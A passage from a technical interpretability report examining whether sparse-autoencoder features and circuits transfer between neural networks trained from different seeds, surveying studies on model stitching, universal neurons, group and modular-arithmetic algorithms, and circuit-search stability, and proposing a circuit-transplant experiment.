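For given c and a, the minimum is 1 − (ca)², reached when r = ca. Li's limit is 0.25, so ca must be at least 0.87. Two latents with c = 0.7 can't get below 0.51 even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. The formula applies to the layer, not the final output, but applying the 0.25 limit to it wrongly predicted the result of the output test for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting.

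Activation similarity also depends on the inputs, so two latents can match well on one kind of text and badly on another. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this with optimal transport, a generalisation of one-to-one pairing that lets a latent split its weight among several partners. Each latent's weight is its energy, the average square of its activation. They looked for an allocation that favours pairs with similar activations, with a penalty to discourage it from being too concentrated.

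Five autoencoders with 64 latents each were trained on a tiny language model, TinyStories-1M, and compared on stories about animals and stories about families. The average mismatch between autoencoders was 2.6% higher on the family stories, and it was higher for all ten pairs. The same autoencoders were used for both topics, so the difference came from the choice of stories alone. About 64% of it came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and the rest from changes in which latents were active together. In three larger models with ten seeds each, the overall difference was too small to distinguish from zero, although for a GPT-2 model with five seeds this was partly because the two kinds of change cancelled out.

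Matching can also be lopsided. In one pair of TinyStories autoencoders, two latents were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's weight. The second latent seems to cover what the first does and more, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

Much of the disagreement between seeds came from weak latents. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by energy on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The strongest latents, with half of the total energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that rarely active latents are less stable. An interpreter who studies only the most active latents can therefore expect better agreement than the overall figures,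 but someone looking for unusual behaviour may want to find rare features.

### Using one network's autoencoder on another

Researchers can test whether latents carry over from network A to network B in three ways. They can move A's autoencoder to B unchanged, move it and then continue training it on B, or train a separate autoencoder on each network and compare the latents. If B is an exact reordering of A's neurons, the moved autoencoder carries over perfectly, but separately trained autoencoders would still disagree as much as two trained on a single network from different seeds.

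In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved autoencoders between language models of different sizes from the same family. A permutation can't relate layers of different widths, so they learned two linear maps with biases, one from each model's residual stream to the other's. They then moved the autoencoder as in the derivation above, replacing P and Pᵀ with the learned maps and adjusting the biases.

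This table compares each autoencoder on its original model with the moved version on the larger model. The added loss is how much the model's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, moved | Added loss, original | Added loss, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
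| GPT-2, small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The moved autoencoders were better than random ones but much worse than the originals. This is partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the moved encoder can't read every direction in the larger model. Two networks of the same width wouldn't have this problem. However, a learned linear map is much more flexible than a permutation, which can only pair single units.

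Some features transferred much better than others. Chen and colleagues classed a feature as structural if it stayed active when another model rewrote a sentence to change its meaning but keep its structure, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly.

They also transferred single directions that make a model answer in a particular language. A direction for German taken from the 2B Gemma model made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a direction computed in the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. A map that works well on average can therefore lose a particular feature almost completely, so anyone who relies on a single transferred feature needs to check that feature.

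Fine-tuned models are an easier case, because they inherit their units from the original model and need no alignment. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. Those models share all of their early training, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained from different seeds.

### Retraining a moved autoencoder

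Chen and colleagues also used the moved autoencoder as the starting point for training on the larger model. For Pythia, this reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than starting from random weights, including the computation used to learn the maps. The decoder directions turned less during training than they did from a random start.

This shows that the moved latents are a good place to start, but it is weaker evidence that the larger model has the same features. The experiments with different seeds show that many different sets of latents reconstruct activations about equally well, so training may settle on a set close to where it began. To test this, one could train several autoencoders on A from different seeds, move each one to B, and retrain them. If each stayed close to its starting point, the final latents would depend more on the start than on B.

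Starting autoencoders from the same random seed can make their features falsely appear to agree. Balagansky and colleagues reported good matches between autoencoders trained on adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

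### Autoencoders trained independently on different networks

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) studied networks that differ only in their seeds, the closest published case to the aligned networks in this report. They asked whether two networks might represent the same features but spread them over their units differently. This can happen through superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units because each unit helps represent several.

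Suppose that features vary independently with equal variance, and that a unit in A responds to one feature while its best match in B responds equally to that feature and two others. The correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or about 0.58, although both networks represent the feature. If the unit in B responds equally to n features, including the one in A, the correlation is 1/√n. Now suppose that one unit in A combines features 1 and 2 equally and another combines 3 and 4, while the units in B combine 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. The best-matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

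The low correlations between aligned units may therefore understate how much two networks have in common. Longon and colleagues prove that if both networks mix the same sparse features in a sufficiently well-behaved way, and a method recovers those features exactly, the recovered features match except in order and sign. This is a best case, because real autoencoders don't recover features exactly.

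They tested the idea on small networks trained from different seeds to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. When they compared units by the features each one combined, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its closest counterpart. They then trained an autoencoder on each network and compared the latents by soft matching, which pairs latents by how they respond and lets one latent divide its weight among several partners.

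With 16 or 32 units, the latents matched much better than the units, but with eight they matched worse, possibly because the two networks had kept different features. In the deep layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, latents also matched better than units. These results are good evidence that comparing single units can miss shared features, but a better average score doesn't guarantee that any particular latent has a counterpart.

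Other researchers have compared networks that differ in more than their seeds. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from different language models by the correlation of their activations, then asked whether the decoder directions had a similar arrangement in both models. They used two measures:

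- SVCCA looks for linear combinations in the two sets of directions that correlate as strongly as possible.
- Representational similarity analysis checks whether latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other.

SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70 between sparse-autoencoder features from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA allows any linear transformation of each feature set, while representational similarity analysis depends on the distances between features within each set. The two sets therefore have related overall layouts, but their within-set distances agree only weakly.

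Lan and colleagues also filtered the pairs before measuring, typically keeping about 20%. They dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation or similar tokens, pairs with no word in common among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. The results therefore support the claim that different models share some related features, but not that most latents in one model have a counterpart in the other.

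In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) made a broader comparison of 24 models of text, images or both. They trained a separate top-k autoencoder on each set of representations and measured how often two models gave an item the same nearest neighbours. Agreement was usually higher for the sparse latents than for the original representations, especially when one model processed text and the other images. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that processed the same kind of data.

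They also found the one-to-one pairing of latents that gave the highest correlation between two models. That correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the result for randomly shuffled items. This rules out chance but doesn't show that the typical pair is close, because with so many latents and examples, even a modest correlation would be that far above the shuffled result.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) likewise found that one vision model's latents usually predict another model's activations better than the first model's raw activations do. Some of that improvement might arise merely because there are more latents than raw activations to predict from. Longon and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their matching tests by comparing trained autoencoders with random ones of the same design.

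Another approach avoids matching altogether. As Li describes it, Thasarathan and colleagues' universal sparse autoencoder trains on several vision models at once, with one shared set of latents. The latents then correspond by construction, which makes it convenient to give them common labels. But because the training favors latents that serve all the models, it can't show whether separately trained autoencoders would have found the same ones.

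### What remains untested on aligned networks

No published experiment appears to apply any of these tests to networks aligned by permuting their units. Chen and colleagues moved and retrained autoencoders using learned maps between models of different sizes. Longon and colleagues trained autoencoders independently on networks from different seeds, but matched the latents by their activations, which doesn't require aligning the networks' weights.

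The closest experiment with permutations transferred a pruning mask, a list of which weights to keep, which is simpler than an autoencoder. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) used activation matching to carry the mask from one network to another with a different random start. The aim was to train the second network with most of its weights missing. A mask can help training even if it fits the second network only roughly, but a latent's label is wrong if the latent responds to something else.

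Tests on aligned networks could start by measuring e, which takes a single pass over some data and shows how far each latent's input moves and whether the latent switches. The reconstruction error of the moved autoencoder on B would then show how much of B's activity A's latents leave out. Random permutations would be a useful control, particularly for very wide networks, which can connect even when their paired units are unrelated.

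For independently trained autoencoders, the right baseline is a second autoencoder trained on A with a different seed. Suppose 42% of latents match between the two autoencoders on A. If 40% match between A and the aligned B, differences between the networks explain little of the mismatch, although most latents still have no match. If only 10% match, either the differences between the networks affect the latents or the alignment has paired the units badly.

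Comparing the latents by their activations as well would help distinguish these explanations. Decoder directions in A and B are comparable only after alignment, so a bad pairing of units lowers decoder similarity. A bad pairing does not affect activation similarity, which depends only on when each latent is active.

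## Whether circuits carry over between aligned networks

A latent describes what a network represents in one layer. A circuit also involves claims about how components connect and what happens when someone interferes with them. For a circuit found in network A to carry over to an aligned network B, three things have to hold:

- **Components:** the units in B that correspond to A's circuit respond as A's units do.
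- **Connections:** the same pairs of units are connected, with similar weights.
- **Effects:** removing or patching these units changes B's behaviour as it changed A's.

### Circuits under exact reordering

All three hold if B is an exact reordering of A. Let x be the activations of one layer in A, and let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in the circuit and a 0 for every other unit. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero turns x into Mx. In B, the activations are Px, the reordered circuit is PMPᵀ, and the next layer's weights are WPᵀ, so the next layer receives

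WPᵀ · PMPᵀ · Px = WMx,

exactly as in A. Patching works the same way, because the replacement activations are also reordered copies of A's. Each connection moves with the two units it joins, so its weight doesn't change.

Nearly equivalent networks can have matching components and connections, yet removing the same component can affect their outputs differently. Suppose networks A and B each have one input that feeds two hidden ReLU units with weights of 1. The outgoing weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in A, and 0.5 and 0.5 in B. The two networks give the same output on every input, and so does any network whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs. But removing unit 1 reduces A's output by 90% and B's by 50%. The smallest circuit that preserves at least 80% of the output therefore has one unit in A and two in B.

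### Pruning masks moved to an aligned network

The closest experiment to moving a circuit uses pruning masks. Sharma and colleagues took the masks from one of the pruned VGG-16 networks described earlier. After each round of pruning, they had reset the remaining weights to their values at epoch 5 of 150 and then retrained the network. Twelve rounds, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, leave 0.8¹², or about 7%, of the original weights.

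They then trained a second network from a different seed and aligned it to the first by weight matching. They reset its weights to their values at epoch 5, applied the first network's mask and retrained it. With only 7% of its weights left, it still reached the accuracy of a full network. Without alignment, a network pruned with the same mask fell short of that accuracy at every level of pruning.

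The aligned mask from A also beat a simpler method, which removes B's smallest weights all at once and then retrains B. The simpler method stopped matching the unpruned network's accuracy after fewer weights had been removed. The mask from A therefore contained useful information about B that a single ranking of B's weights by size did not provide.

*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* tested more networks, using activation matching. This table shows test accuracy when the mask keeps 10% of the weights and retraining starts from epoch 25. The "original" column shows the accuracy with A's mask on A itself.

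| Network and dataset | Original | Moved to B, aligned | Moved to B, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| ResNet20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 61.3% | 59.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Alignment helped in every row, but by less than 2 percentage points. The benefit grew with heavier pruning, reaching about 4 points in wide CIFAR-100 networks that kept 3% of their weights. On ImageNet, where the alignment was less accurate, the aligned mask did much worse than the original.

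The unaligned column shows why these results are weaker evidence than a circuit that works unchanged would be. An unaligned mask keeps the wrong connections, yet the first ResNet20 still came within 3 points of the original after retraining. The remaining weights can adapt to almost any reasonable mask. A circuit is a claim about what the trained weights already do, so retraining B before testing the circuit could create the mechanism the test is meant to detect.

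A mask also doesn't determine what the network learns. In the same study, the researchers retrained five standard-width ResNet20s from different starting weights, each with its own aligned copy of one mask. These networks disagreed with one another on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, close to their 10.6% error rate, as is typical of networks from different seeds. Networks that shared both the mask and the early weights disagreed on only 3.5%. Because a mask applies to the whole task, it also doesn't identify the parts responsible for any particular behaviour.

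### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching components without moving anything between networks. They compared five GPT-2 models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, for each feed-forward neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others.

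Some correlation would appear even if individual neurons had no special role. To allow for this, they also measured the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of each layer and subtracted it. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

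Permutation alignment can't improve on these correlations. The researchers searched every layer of the other model and let several neurons share a best match, whereas a permutation must stay within a layer and use each neuron once. A circuit made of ordinary GPT-2 neurons is therefore unlikely to have a close neuron-by-neuron counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

The neurons that did recur were often easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter, some to a comma in the previous position and others to medical text. They also tended to recur in all the models. For a typical universal neuron, the best correlation differed by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar of the four other models.

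The general layout of the network was more stable across seeds than its individual neurons, most of which had no close match in the other models. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumbered them near the end.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that counted as universal fell from 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 to 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

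They also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing non-universal ones had little effect. The second result is surprising if it means removing the other 94% of feed-forward neurons, but this is unclear because the paper refers to the removed neurons both as "all" non-universal neurons and as controls. The experiment suggests that universal neurons matter within each model, but it doesn't test whether two matched neurons have the same effect in their respective models.

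Because of superposition, single neurons may also be the wrong parts to compare. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) instead compares attention heads across seeds, using each head's table of scores between tokens. When two models read the same text, their tables have the same rows and columns, so comparing them doesn't require aligning the models' internal coordinates first.

### One algorithm built from different parts

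Small networks trained on mathematical tasks allow a more complete comparison, because researchers can work out nearly everything they do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

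The networks solved the task with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The trained networks worked in three steps:

1. The input weights look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

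When c is the right answer, the matrix in the last step is the identity, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in two network designs, across seven groups with four seeds each. But every group has several basic representations, and networks trained from different seeds used different ones. In 50 networks trained on the reorderings of five objects, the most common choices were a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional representation, but some networks used others, and the number used also varied. The researchers describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

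The choice of representation determines what individual units do. In one network, 119 hidden units worked with the four-dimensional representation, seven worked with the one-dimensional one, and two were always off. Removing the four-dimensional part of the computation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the one-dimensional part raised it only to 0.0009.

If network B used a five-dimensional representation instead, no reordering of units would give A's 119 units proper counterparts. Both networks would still multiply matrices that represent the group's elements, but only A would have units that compute the four-dimensional matrices.

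### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that do equally well at modular addition (clock-face arithmetic) can also use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many place the numbers around a circle, then find the answer in one of two ways.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

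The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15° gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle.

If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms score a possible answer c as follows:

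clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, except that the pizza score is zero for every answer when its first factor is zero. That factor also shrinks the right answer's lead over the others when a and b are far apart. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle kept and 91.4% with three.

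Zhong and colleagues compared networks that all had 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so no tolerance on accuracy could separate them, but their logits could. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The wrong formula still fitted fairly well, so a moderately good fit isn't enough to identify an algorithm.

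This example is less relevant to aligned networks because the algorithm depended mainly on the network's design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much each transformer used its learned attention pattern instead of giving every position equal attention. Networks that relied heavily on learned attention tended to use the clock algorithm, and the others the pizza algorithm. Wider networks had to rely more on learned attention before they switched to the clock algorithm. Alignment usually compares networks with the same design and training procedure, and these would often use the same algorithm.

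Networks near the boundary between the two algorithms could mix them. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers did not explain most of the other solutions.

### When the search causes the disagreement

Even if A and B work identically, a circuit search may return different circuits for them. Sometimes the cause is a near-tie at a cut-off, as in the earlier example. The sample of inputs also matters, because a component's measured effect varies from one input to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that fast approximations of the effect add more error.

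*CircuitSteer* (2026) shows roughly how large this problem can be. The researchers searched for circuits in one language model, Gemma-2-2B, once with each of two random samples of examples. They measured overlap as the number of edges the two circuits shared divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If repeating the search on A gave an overlap of 0.58, the same overlap between A and an aligned B would be no evidence that the networks differ.

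In the same experiment, the researchers got a more stable description by averaging the directions of the features in each circuit to make a vector for steering the model's behaviour. These vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 between samples, because replacing a few edges has little effect on the average.

Overlap can also look low merely because one circuit is larger. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the overlap is only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. It compared circuits from three random seeds on four language tasks:

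| Task | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person in a sentence | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grammatical agreement | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.76 | 0.94 |

On the first task, the circuits had nearly the same core and differed mainly in how many edges they included beyond it. The overlap was 205 times that expected for two random sets of edges of the same sizes, so even the lowest figure in the table is far above chance.

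Better methods can remove much of the noise. *Certified Circuits* repeatedly deletes random parts of the example set and keeps only components that the search selects often enough. It leaves borderline components undecided. Over 40 runs on each of 100 ImageNet classes, pairs of circuits had an average overlap of 0.973.

Even when a search is repeatable, the circuit it finds may not be the only one that works. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained had many perfect circuits, and they also found that a single algorithm could match the activations of several different groups of units. If A and B each contain the same two perfect circuits, a search might reliably return the first for A and the second for B. The reported circuits would then differ, even though both work in both networks.

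### A transplant without retraining

One can test network A's circuit directly in network B. No published experiment appears to have done this with permutation-aligned networks, though some work comes close. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) reorders two networks' neurons to match before combining parts of both. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) predicts how important each component is in one language model from the importance scores in another. It uses a learned matrix instead of a permutation, so it can blend the scores of many components.

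The group-operation networks would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how their circuits work. Some pairs of seeds use the same representations and others don't, so there are cases where a transplant has a chance of working and cases where it should fail. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train A and B from different seeds and align B to A by activation matching. Check that random pairings give a much higher loss barrier.
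2. Find a circuit in A and record the effect of removing or patching each unit.
3. Use the permutation to mark the corresponding units and connections in B, without changing B's weights.
4. Set everything outside the marked circuit to its average activation in B, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
5. Restore those parts, then remove or patch the marked units one at a time and compare the effects with those in A.

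Interpreting the result requires three comparisons. Applying the procedure to a reordered copy of A checks the code, because it should reproduce A's results exactly. A circuit found directly in B shows how well a circuit of that size can perform in B. Random circuits with the same number of units in each layer show how much of the behaviour would survive by chance.

Suppose B's own circuit preserves 95% of the behaviour, random circuits preserve 20%, and A's circuit preserves 93% after the transplant. A's circuit then carries over by the faithfulness test, even if the search on B picked different units. The comparison in step 5 would show whether the individual units also have the same effects.

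If A's circuit preserves only 25%, either B works differently or the alignment has paired the wrong units. A learned matrix could help distinguish these two cases. If the permutation fails but the matrix maps A's circuit to a faithful one in B, B probably has a related mechanism whose parts don't correspond one to one. The researchers would have to fit the matrix on some behaviours and test it on others, since a flexible enough matrix could memorise B's circuits.

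For image classifiers, reliance on the planted box that Lubana and colleagues used would be a good behaviour to test. A researcher could find the units that A uses to detect the box's position, remove their counterparts in B, and check whether B stops relying on the box but still recognises the objects. This would also test a practical use of circuits: removing an unwanted behaviour from a new network without searching it from scratch.
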